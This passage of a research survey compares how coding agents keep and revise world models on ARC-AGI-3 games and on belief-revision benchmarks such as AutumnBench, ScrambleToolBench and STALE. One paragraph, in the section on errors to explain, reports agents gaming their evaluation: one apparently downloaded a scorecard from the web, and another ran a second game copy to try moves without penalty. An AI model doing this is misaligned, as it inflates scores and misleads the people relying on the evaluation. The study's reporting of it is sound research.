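The agent may never find out that rule B is wrong. Suppose level 3 also has a long way round to the goal. A planner that uses rule B treats the corridor as blocked, takes the long way and wins. Let *R* be the histories that the agent reaches by following its program's plans, and *E* the histories after which the program mispredicts the result of its own next action. The error stays hidden as long as

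*E* ∩ *R* = ∅

Lehmann and colleagues report a case in which several theories fit the same observations. In the game tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of a hidden allowance of moves is left. After one move the bar had 63 cells, which fits any allowance from 43 to 127. After two moves it had 61, which narrows the range to 43–51. The true allowance was 50. A program that assumed 43 would have drawn these bars correctly but would have predicted that the attempt would end seven moves too early.

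### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, regular simplification and exact replay, so its score could not show which of them mattered. In July 2026 Rodionov added them one at a time in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*:

- The *textual* agent has to keep a written description of the game.
- The *executable* agent also has to keep a simulator and a planner as code, organised however it likes.
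- The *simplification* agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The *verification* agent also has to follow a fixed template for its code. It receives programs that replay every recorded attempt and report any cell that differs, and instructions to run them after each change.

Each agent played each of the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. It started every game with an empty workspace. Token use below is in millions of output tokens, with each input token counted as a sixth of an output token, or a sixtieth if the provider had cached it.

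| Model and effort | | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | Score | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | **39.16** |
| | Cost | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | Score | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | **53.72** |
| | Cost | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | Score | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | **65.64** |
| | Cost | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Score | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | **74.78** |
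| | Cost | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

The verification agent scored highest in all four settings, but its lead over the next best agent ranged from 0.62 to 6.79 points. Keeping the theory as code did not reliably help on its own. The executable agent's score differed from the textual agent's by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points. Simplification then raised the score by 3.39 to 8.38 points in three settings and lowered it by 2.94 points in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that had not yet formed a stable model.

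The choice of model and reasoning effort affected the score more than any of this. The average across the four agents rose from 34.36 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.52 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort.

The textual agent has the same files, command line and Python as the others. It can write a short program whenever one would help, and it can reuse code from earlier in the conversation. It differs only in not having to maintain a simulator, so the study doesn't measure how well an agent would do if it couldn't run code.

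We can't credit the verification agent's lead to exact replay alone, because that agent also received the template and several helper programs and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent. But extra computing isn't enough by itself to raise scores. With GPT-5.4 at high effort, the simplification agent used over 50% more tokens than the textual agent and scored lower.

### One game that went wrong

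With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification agent scored 4.76 on the game r11l and left five levels unfinished, while the textual agent scored 90.56. In the other three settings, the verification agent scored 47.62, 100.00 and 85.93 on this game. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision, in which the agent keeps working within a mistaken account of the game instead of looking for what it has missed. In a batch of runs that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, a verification agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61.

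A full score on r11l would have raised the agent's average by 3.8 points. Its lead over the textual agent at that setting was 2.27 points, so one unlucky game can change the average by more than the difference between two designs. Each game was run once, so we can't tell how often such failures happen. The agent's first place across four settings is better evidence than its lead in any one of them.

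Rodionov later changed the harness to interrupt an agent that kept losing on a level and prompt it to state what it might have overlooked and how its next attempt would differ. The verification agent's score rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but this version also had a faster game client, and it was again run only once.

All 25 games were public before GPT-5.5 came out, so the model may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agents, which makes recall harder but does not rule it out.

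The same concern applies to a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97 and the textual agent 92.34. At maximum effort, they scored 98.77 and 95.97, and both finished all 183 levels. The verification agent used 23% fewer actions at that setting but 3.4 times as many tokens. Checking a simulator against observations still helped a little, but this model could finish every public game without being told to keep a simulator.

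In OpenAI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on these games even with its reasoning preserved. The two harnesses differ in several ways, but giving the model a workspace with files and Python seems to help far more than requiring it to maintain a world model there.

### Accurate predictions and a lower score

Lehmann and colleagues found a similar jump with Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 4.79 on the public games in ARC Prize's standard harness and 79.07 in Tycho, their coding-agent system, even without a world-model program. To study when such a program is worth building, they compared four policies, again with one run each. In two of them, a second agent called the builder writes the program, and only the player chooses moves.

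| Who edits the program, and when | Score | Levels finished | Next grids predicted correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| The player, when it wants to | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| The builder, when the player asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | about $6,510 |
| The builder, after every failed check | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | about $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but the agent scored lower than when the player decided when to request repairs. The 88.1% figure covers only moves for which a working program was ready in time, which was about half of the moves under automatic repair. Repairs also used up the agent's budget of model calls, and five of its games ended because it reached the limit. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the 25 games, the results did not settle whether automatic repair or repair on request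 scored higher.

The best policy's advantage over having no program was more robust, but it can't have come from following simulated plans, because the builder's planner returned only 11 readable plans under that policy and the agent never followed one to the end of a level. The builder's advice may have helped in other ways, such as by making the player state its theory clearly enough for somebody else to code.

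A program's potential contribution is easier to see in individual games. In cd82, the painting game on which Opus 4.7 had scored zero, Opus 4.8's program reproduced all 38 moves from the earlier levels that Lehmann and colleagues could grade. It then found a 13-move solution to the next level, which the agent completed on its first attempt.

A failed prediction helped the agent in tu93. GPT-5.6 Sol's program predicted that the player could step into a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The step was safe, but the patrol exploded instead. The builder worked out a rule for such collisions and checked the rule against all 168 moves it had to explain. The builder then found a 12-move route that used the new rule to remove two other hazards, and the agent followed it to the goal.

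In ka59, the program assumed that every piston extends downwards, and a search of all 6,888 states reachable under that assumption found no solution to the level. This failure led the agent to consider that pistons might extend away from whatever surface supports them. The first move of its new plan also tested this idea, and the agent finished the level in 45 moves, compared with a human baseline of 132.

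Replay did not help in this way in sk48. Claude Opus 4.8's builder simulated the moving parts correctly but did not know the goal. It interpreted a picture on the screen in several ways, worked out how to reach each supposed goal, and had the player carry out each plan. After 314 actions and 13 calls to the builder, the agent had not finished one level. The simulation could match every recorded move without the right goal because the record contained no winning move. An accurate simulator can increase the effort wasted on a mistaken goal, since it lets the agent pursue that goal efficiently.

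In November 2026 Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with four newer models. Every combination of model and policy now averaged at least 98.68, so they compared the number of actions instead. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra built programs without being required to, and used about 2–6% fewer actions with a program than without one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never built programs unless the harness required it. Automatic repair then reduced their number of actions by 6–14%, at roughly three times the cost. Automatic repair looks better here than in the first study, but the harness and its limits had also changed.

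### Rules that carry over to other tasks

Tycho's and Rodionov's agents start each game with an empty workspace, so their programs can't show whether a learned rule helps elsewhere. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, keep rules from one task to the next. Each rule has the form

*C* ∧ *A* ⇒ *Y*

which means that if condition *C* holds and the agent takes action *A*, then *Y* will follow. In the household simulation ALFWorld, for example, cooling an object works only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge.

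The observation that suggests a rule does not count as evidence for it. In the household tasks, the system may use a rule only after it has held for at least two different objects in two different episodes. Counterexamples can narrow the rule or remove it from use. The rules never enter the context of the language model that proposes actions. On most of the benchmarks, ordinary code works out what the rules imply and may replace the proposed action. The learned knowledge is therefore in the outside store and affects behaviour through the harness.

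Wang and colleagues compared this with a system that used the same frozen model but no learned rules. On 134 household tasks, the rules raised success from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. The gains fell to 11.2 and 21.6 percentage points when both systems could also retrieve records of past actions. The advantage over WorldEvolver, another system that learns during use, was not statistically significant in any of the four comparisons on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

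There is fairly good evidence that the rules transfer. Between 82% and 87% of the decisions that relied on a rule came in a different type of household task from the one where the rule had qualified. Most of these decisions used general rules about going to places and picking things up. Rules for cooling, heating and cleaning applied only within their own type of task, but they extended to new objects. In one run, the agent used a cooling rule it had learned from bread and lettuce to take a mug to the fridge before trying to cool it, and finished in ten decisions. The system without rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and ran out of time.

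Wang and colleagues also changed an environment without telling the agent. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and keys, the blue key opened a door for 20 episodes and the green key opened it for the next 20. The red key, which matched the door's colour, never worked. In one variant, the agent could lift the target box only when the door was shut and it was carrying nothing. In that variant, the full system succeeded in 61.7% of episodes before the switch, when it was still learning, and in 95.0% after it. The system without rules never succeeded.

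In one run, the door rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and these two failures led the system to discard its old evidence. The system started succeeding again in episode 24 and had confirmed a rule about the green key by episode 26. On new layouts with every colour and room renamed, the full system still solved 80.8% of episodes, so it can't have been relying on familiar names.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered in MiniGrid.

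| Change | Success with the change | Full system on the same layouts |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has no learned rules | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| The agent runs no experiments | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| The agent learns rules but never carries out their plans | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| A rule counts after one supporting case | 68.3% | 69.6% |

In the third row, an agent that learned rules but never carried out a plan based on them still succeeded in more than half of the episodes. Its experiments often took it through the door and close to the box, where the frozen model's own proposal could finish the task. Much of the success therefore came from exploring, although the stored rules may have influenced which experiments the agent ran. The last row does not support requiring independent confirmation, and Wang and colleagues report it as a null result. MiniGrid is deterministic, so one observation is less likely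 to mislead there than in a noisy environment.

Experiments were also essential in Reactor Lab, a task from the DiscoveryWorld simulation. The agent has to measure crystals, find a formula that links a property of the crystal to a reactor's frequency, and set the right frequency for a new crystal. Wang and colleagues' system completed 17 of 24 instances, and the three systems they compared it with completed none. Wang and colleagues also gave their system a formula learned on other instances but allowed it no experiments. The general form of the formula carried over, and the system could name the relevant property, but it lacked the right numbers, which it needed measurements to find. It completed none of ten instances.

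A counterexample can lead an agent to drop a correct rule if the agent can't observe all of the rule's conditions. In a task about growing plants, an early version of the system dropped a correct rule about nutrients because nothing grew in a plot with the right soil. A plant also needs a seed, and the agent could not see whether the plot contained one.

### A rulebook and several theories at once

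Zhao and colleagues' agent in *MEMENTO 3* writes its theory first as a rulebook in ordinary language and then as code. The code has to do something in every case, even where the rulebook leaves a question open. After a failed prediction, the agent decides whether the rule was wrong or the code implemented it incorrectly. It accepts a new version only if the code reproduces the whole record and the language model judges that the code follows the rulebook. The check against the record is exact, but the check against the rulebook relies on the same frozen model that wrote both texts.

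An extended version addresses the problem that an agent following a wrong theory may never make the observation that would refute it. It keeps several rulebooks and programs, checks all of them against the same record, and picks at random among their different plans. In the corridor, an agent that kept both rules would sometimes follow rule A, push the box into column 7 and refute rule B. This only works if the agent has generated the correct theory.

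The version with a single theory finished all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games using 44% as many actions as humans. Some current models finish the same games without maintaining a program, so this result is weak evidence that the program was necessary. In Pong, the agent's code won all three test games 21–0 without calling the language model, so the skill during play was entirely in the code. However, the model had almost certainly read about Pong in training, so it may not have had to discover much.

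### Errors to explain and answers to copy

These cases suggest that a tool improves an agent's world model more when it returns an error the agent has to explain than when it returns an answer the agent can copy. The explosion in tu93 gave the agent no next move to copy, so the agent had to find a rule that explained the explosion and everything before it. That rule then helped the agent with hazards it had not yet faced.

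Rodionov discovered by accident that, in early versions of the harness, one agent had apparently downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web, and another had apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves without penalty. Either action could raise an agent's score without the agent having to work out a rule.

The small margins in Rodionov's later study count against a strong version of this claim. The verification agent received a precise report of every mismatch, yet it beat the textual agent by only 2.27 to 13.05 points. One explanation is that the textual agent also had errors to learn from, because every real move showed whether its expectation was right and it could write its own checks. Rodionov suggests something like this but did not test it. If this is correct, the study compared two ways of noticing errors and did not test an agent that lacked them. Wang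 and colleagues' agent without experiments lost most of its chances to be proved wrong, and its success rate fell sharply. But it also lost the exploration that had brought it close to the box, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of errors either.

An error message can also help an agent without being about the environment. In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents store what they learn about objects and procedures as Python code. The harness checks only that the code runs, not that its predictions are true. On a set of crafting tasks, removing this check reduced success from 49.6% to 39.3%, a larger drop than removing either kind of stored knowledge caused. A recipe with the wrong ingredient could still pass the check, so the agents benefited from keeping broken code out of their notes, not from having their beliefs about crafting corrected.

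Tycho's automatic repair is the hardest case for the claim. It forced the builder to deal with one mismatch after another, and the resulting programs were accurate, but the first study found no clear benefit over letting the player choose. A wrong cell in a counter triggers a repair just as a wrong rule about walls does, even if only the rule affects the next move. In the November study, between 31% and 45% of the plans that ended a level under automatic repair had run into a contradiction on the way. The builder corrected the program, and the agent continued with the same actions. Correcting the program improves the agent's decisions only if they depended on the part that was wrong.

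## When the environment changes: outdated notes and failures to revise

A harness can immediately report when a simulator predicts the wrong cell, but nothing flags a notebook sentence that has become outdated. An agent that relies on notes has to decide for itself whether a surprising result means that the environment has changed. It can err by revising its notes too readily or by keeping outdated ones too long.

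### What one failure is worth

Suppose an agent's notes list a search tool. The agent is 95% sure that the tool still works and gives a 5% chance that somebody has removed it. A working tool times out on 10% of calls, and a removed one times out every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is gone after *n* timeouts in a row is

P(removed | *n* timeouts) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ)

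| Timeouts in a row | Probability that the tool is gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

After one timeout, the tool probably still works, so an agent that writes "search tool removed" has revised its notes too soon. The mistake can last, because an agent that never calls the tool again never sees it work. An agent that still plans to use the tool after three timeouts has waited too long to revise. One successful call would show that the tool has not been removed.

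These figures assume that the timeouts are independent. If the server sometimes goes down for an hour, three failed calls within a minute provide little more evidence than one, and the agent should wait before it tries again. To revise correctly, the agent therefore needs to know why tools fail as well as how many calls have failed.

A model that revises its beliefs by a similar amount whatever it learns will overreact to weak evidence and may still underreact to strong evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's poker hand with the correct probabilities. The model's revisions were three to six times too large, and the correlation between their size and the strength of the evidence was only about 0.06.

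### A rule that changes after free exploration

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built a test that includes changes of this kind. Their general procedure, WorldTest, has two phases. The agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward, and may reset it as often as it likes. It then has to complete a task in a modified version of that environment. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each:

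- *Masked prediction:* the agent sees a sequence of pictures with parts hidden, and chooses what belongs in the last one from six options.
- *Change detection:* one of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report the first step at which the change shows.
- *Planning:* the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

In change detection, a late report earns partial credit, but an early one earns none. Reporting a change after the first unexpected result is therefore a poor strategy, especially in the 17 worlds where the same action can have different results by chance.

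The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People outscored the models in every environment and on every type of task. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt, so the gap is larger than it would be for a typical participant.

The models often kept using rules from the exploration phase after the test had contradicted them, especially in masked prediction, even though their complete history, including the contradicting evidence, stayed in context. Sometimes a model applied the old rule even when its written reasoning identified the contradiction. Warrier and colleagues base this on reading the models' reasoning and don't report how often it happened.

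Some of the difficulty may have started during exploration, because an agent that has not firmly established the old rule has little basis for deciding that a surprising result contradicts it. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, which is a good way to check whether an action has the same effect twice. The models did this much less, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds.

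These scores are dated, and current models are nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3. But its later levels mostly combine earlier rules instead of replacing them, so they rarely test whether an agent can revise what it has learned. AutumnBench is also easier than real use in one respect, because agents know in advance what type of task they will face. In the change-detection task, they know that some rule will change.

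### Seeing the knife and still looking for it

An agent's belief can also be out of date by only one step. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in the household simulation ALFWorld that overlooked what they had just observed. In their example, an agent that needs a knife sees one on the table, concludes that it still has to find one, and searches elsewhere. Such oversights were common in failed attempts.

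The researchers collected 100 of these oversights from two agents, one trained on demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning. At each point they asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact, and compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If *s*(*h*) is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" after the history *h*, their measure is

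*A* = *y* [*s*(*h*) − *s*(∅)]

where *y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The term *s*(∅) is the same difference without any history, and subtracting it removes a general leaning towards one answer. Suppose the knife is on the table, and the model leans towards "yes" by 0.5 without any history but towards "no" by 1 after the history. Then *A* is −1.5, so the agent's belief is wrong.

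They measured this three times in each case:

1. Before the action, *A* was close to zero, so the agent had no clear view.
2. After the action but before its result, *A* was strongly negative. The agent had formed a wrong expectation about what the action would do.
3. After the result, *A* rose a little but stayed negative.

Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. They studied cases in which the agent had ignored the result, so their measurements describe how such failures unfold, not how often agents fail to update. The probe also measures the model's answers to questions, which may differ from whatever guides its actions, although the two were correlated.

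To test whether the wrong belief caused the failures, they added a description of the environment's true state to the context. *A* became positive, and both agents completed many more of the tasks. They conclude that the agents could reason well enough once they had the right belief. But the description may also have given the agents facts they had not yet observed. Repeating only the overlooked observation would have been a cleaner test.

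Their remedy has the agent write down, at every step, what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation matched that expectation, and a revised belief. This raised success rates in every comparison, by 0.7 to 8.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 without training and by more for two small Qwen models trained to follow the procedure. It also did better than having the agent reflect several times, while using slightly less text, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain.

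It is less clear that the improvement comes from comparing expectation with result. In the formula for the first step, the agent already has the observation in its context when it writes what it expected, so it could adjust the "expectation" to fit. The revised belief also replaces the long history, and the shorter context might help by itself.

### Tools that trade places

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an environment that changes after they have begun to learn it. The agent has 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9", and has to find out what each one does by trying it. Each episode has five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. In the *drift* condition, seven of the names swap tools between one task and the next, so each name still works but runs a different tool.

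Every agent could see its earlier calls in the conversation. Some agents also had a memory, which added two tables to the context at every step. One listed what each name does, and the other listed how to complete tasks the agent had solved before. The agent could edit both whenever it acted. The table below shows the effect of memory in the drift condition, with 20 episodes per entry. A call is outdated if it uses a name for the tool that name previously ran.

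| Model | Outdated calls per task, without memory | With memory | Episodes completed, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used outdated names more often with memory, perhaps because wrong entries stayed in its table, but it also completed many more episodes. The number of outdated calls is a poor measure on its own, because an agent usually has to call a name once to discover that it has moved, and an agent that gives up early makes very few calls to outdated names. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 0.02 outdated calls per task and completed no tasks in this condition.

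Drift explains only part of the benchmark's drop in completion rates. The average across 15 models fell from 93% with ordinary tool names to 3% when meaningless names, drift, random timeouts and a time limit were combined. Meaningless names alone lowered it to 32%, and adding only drift lowered it further to 23%. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift.

An agent should repeat a call after a timeout, but not after drift, when the name has moved to a different tool. A name can time out whichever tool it runs, so a timeout is almost no evidence that the name has moved. A moved name produces different evidence, such as another tool's output or a request for different arguments. When 15% of valid calls timed out and no names moved, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately after 72% of timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B never did.

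Toh and colleagues also looked at how well agents used what they already knew to recover from drift. Suppose the agent's table says that A reads files, B tests a connection and C lists folders, and that the three tools have since moved round by one place:

| Call | Tool that answers | Where the table puts that tool | Next name to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists folders | C | C |
| C | Tests a connection | B | B |
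| B | Reads files | A | Found |

The agent was trying to read a file and found the right name by following its own outdated table. With seven names in the cycle, this takes at most six extra calls if the table is complete, and averages 4.25 per task. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 5.6 times that average and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 7.5 times. Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0% of cases, about as often as if it had picked at random. A table of names in memory raised this only to 12.8%.

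These agents remembered much of the old arrangement but made little use of it in working out the new one. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because neither model had tried all 28 tools before the first change or been told that the names would move in a cycle. But the agents had four chances per episode to notice the pattern.

In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that names had changed and cleared its whole table. This probably threw away more correct entries than wrong ones, because three quarters of the names stay where they are at each change, though Toh and colleagues present it as good memory management. An agent makes the same mistake when it gives up on a tool after one timeout.

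### Facts that lapse without anyone saying so

Notes about a person can go out of date without the kind of signal an agent gets when a tool has moved and returns the wrong output. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then mention a broken leg months later. The second statement doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should not plan a bicycle commute for next week.

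Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 cases of this kind and hid the two statements in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In the *direct* cases, both statements are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the *indirect* cases, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg. Each case comes with three separate questions:

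- *Noticing the change:* does the user still cycle to work?
- *Rejecting a false premise:* since the user cycles every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- *Acting on the new state:* can you suggest a commute for this week?

Each cell gives the percentage of direct cases that the system answered correctly, followed by the percentage for indirect cases.

| System | Notices the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the new state |
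|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |

The first four systems read the history directly, and the last two worked from an external store. Qwen3.5-27B detected 76% of the direct changes when asked about them, but accepted the old state in 96% of cases where the question assumed it. A test with only direct questions about whether a fact is still true would miss this failure.

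The low scores for rejecting a false premise partly reflect how the requests are worded. A request that begins "since the user cycles every day" is recent evidence that the user cycles, and somebody whose leg has healed might well write it. A model that accepts the premise may be relying on the latest statement rather than an old one.

Some of the indirect cases also require more confidence than the evidence supports. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Experts checked all the cases, but an agent could reasonably ask whether the user had moved, and it might lose marks for doing so.

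LightMem's failures came mostly after it searched for relevant notes. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions about noticing the change, but still answered 56% of those incorrectly. The problem had begun earlier, when it saved the new information. It found the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but identified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of those. The store therefore kept both the old and new facts, and the model had to work out which was current for each question.

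The models that read the whole history also seemed to wait for the question before connecting the new session to the old one. In two Qwen3.5 models, Chao and colleagues found that tokens in the new session attended little to the old session, while tokens in the question attended to both. This fits the box puzzles, in which models gathered the relevant sentences only once they had the question, though attention patterns alone do not establish what caused an answer.

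### Revising notes when writing them

CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed in response to these failures, settles the conflict when new information arrives. It goes through the following steps:

1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation from the new session.
2. It searches for old entries on the same subject and on subjects that the change might affect. A health problem, for instance, leads it to look at entries about travel.
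3. A language model decides whether to keep each of these entries, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown.
4. When a question comes, only entries still marked as current can serve as a basis for the answer.

The option to record "unknown" is useful because a broken leg rules out the bicycle without revealing how the user gets to work instead.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above the 55.2% scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special memory. The largest improvement was in rejecting false premises. CUPMEM remained far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on the new state. Evidently, a weak model may still fail to work out what to do differently after its memory is corrected, just as agents often gained little from the lessons in their notes.

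Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM for their own benchmark, and *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes it as a prototype for that setting rather than a general-purpose memory. It also uses many tokens. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the indirect cases into episodes in which one agent leaves a team, the others change things, and the first agent returns. On a subset of these episodes, CUPMEM scored 80.6% and used about two million tokens per episode. The system from *TRACE*, which checks old notes only when the agent returns, scored 58.9% with a quarter as many tokens. Simpler methods scored 30–33% with about a ninth as many tokens as CUPMEM.

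Scores on the full set of indirect cases depended heavily on how old notes were handled. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8% when the harness returned all its old notes, 9% when it started again with none, and 89% with TRACE.

Another of Xiong and colleagues' tests, about errors that had spread through a team, shows that an agent can answer accurately even when it has failed to revise its memory properly. With a Qwen3.5 model, an agent that returned with an empty memory answered 96.4% of questions correctly, slightly more than the 94.3% with TRACE. But it had kept none of the old information that was still valid, while TRACE had kept 96% of it and rejected 99% of what was outdated. The agent without a memory could answer from the team's current records, so it did not need to know which of its old notes still held. In a third set of tests, where the new information openly replaced the old, TRACE brought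 no consistent benefit.

### Keeping several explanations open

A memory that can only store "the tool has failed" or "the tool works" cannot record a probability such as 0.34. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that this makes errors reinforce themselves, because an agent that has stored "failed" stops calling the tool. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several explanations for the same observation, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on calls, each with its own confidence. When the agent consults its memory, it gets all of these explanations.

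New evidence of strength Δ in favour of an explanation changes its confidence to

*p*′ = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

In BeliefMem, a language model estimates Δ, and every new explanation starts with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. After one timeout, BeliefMem would therefore store a permanent failure with a confidence of at least 0.7, compared with the correct probability of 0.34 in the earlier example. If each timeout has a strength of 0.7, the confidence rises to 0.91 after the second timeout and 0.97 after the third, compared with the correct 0.84 and 0.98. When an observation supports a different explanation, the old one drops to 0.25 regardless of the observation's strength, although a successful call should reduce the probability of removal to zero and a doubtful report should hardly change it.

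Liao and colleagues state that these numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. They mainly keep an alternative in view so that the agent may try the tool again. This seems to help. When the researchers planted false conclusions in an ALFWorld agent's memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

BeliefMem also had the highest average success rate on ALFWorld, 59.9% using half of the available records, against 54.0% for the next best system. Replacing its scored explanations with single conclusions lowered the rate to 28.7%. But Mem0, an existing system that also stores single conclusions, reached 39.8%, so the loss of uncertainty may not explain the whole drop.

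### Tests with too little to revise

The other benchmark for BeliefMem was LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about long conversations, which may contain too few contradictions to test revision at all. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that does apply Bayes' rule and stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. On three LoCoMo conversations, Singh replaced this with a simple rule that always keeps the latest value, and accuracy did not fall. Singh's explanation is that ordinary conversations rarely contain unreliable statements that conflict with earlier ones.

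The tie may also come from Singh's formula, which treats each statement as 99% reliable by default. At that reliability, one mention puts any value with a prior probability above about 1% in first place, so the Bayesian memory will usually favour the latest value too. The experiment could therefore have ended in a tie even if LoCoMo contained contradictions, which it may not.

Singh then wrote a test full of contradictions and outdated statements, and had the memory estimate each statement's reliability from how confidently it was worded. The Bayesian memory now scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a language model that read the raw statements. Probabilities helped once the system had a rough estimate of how reliable each piece of evidence was. But these estimates are easy to inflate. A confidently worded falsehood received a reliability of 0.96, so Singh also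 capped each statement's reliability according to its source.

*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) also criticises the common benchmarks, because they grade an agent's answers without looking at its store. It adds that tests of conflicting information usually present the conflict along with the question, so they do not check whether the system dealt with the conflict when it saved the information. Newer tests are more demanding. One, cited in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), simulates 1,000 sessions with contradictions and noise. *RECON* (2026) withdraws a piece of evidence and tests whether the system can identify which conclusions lose their support and which still stand on other grounds.

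### Learning when to stay put

An agent that always keeps the latest value can score well on a test that contains only real changes. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures three abilities separately: changing a belief when the evidence changes, keeping it when the evidence adds nothing new, and ignoring remarks that are not evidence. The paper calls the combination *contextual belief management*.

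In one of the two tasks, the model must list the rules that could explain why some triples of numbers count as correct. A small version might have three possible rules: the numbers increase, their sum is more than 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5.

| New information | Rules that remain possible | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) is correct | All three | |
| (1, 2, 3) is incorrect | Sum | |
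| Correction: (1, 2, 3) is correct after all | Increasing, difference | Changing |
| (2, 3, 4) is correct | Increasing, difference | Keeping |
| "I'm an expert, and it's the sum." | Increasing, difference | Ignoring |

The correction is harder than an ordinary update because the model has to restore two rules it had excluded. All the evidence is in the model's context, and a program can compute the correct list after every line.

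Qwen3.5-9B failed on 60% of the corrections in this task, 47% of the cases where it should have kept its list, and 84% of the cases with irrelevant remarks. The scoring is strict because failing any one of three runs counts as failing the case. If the runs were independent, a 60% failure rate would mean that the model failed about 26% of single runs. Appeals to authority, like the one in the last row, hurt performance most.

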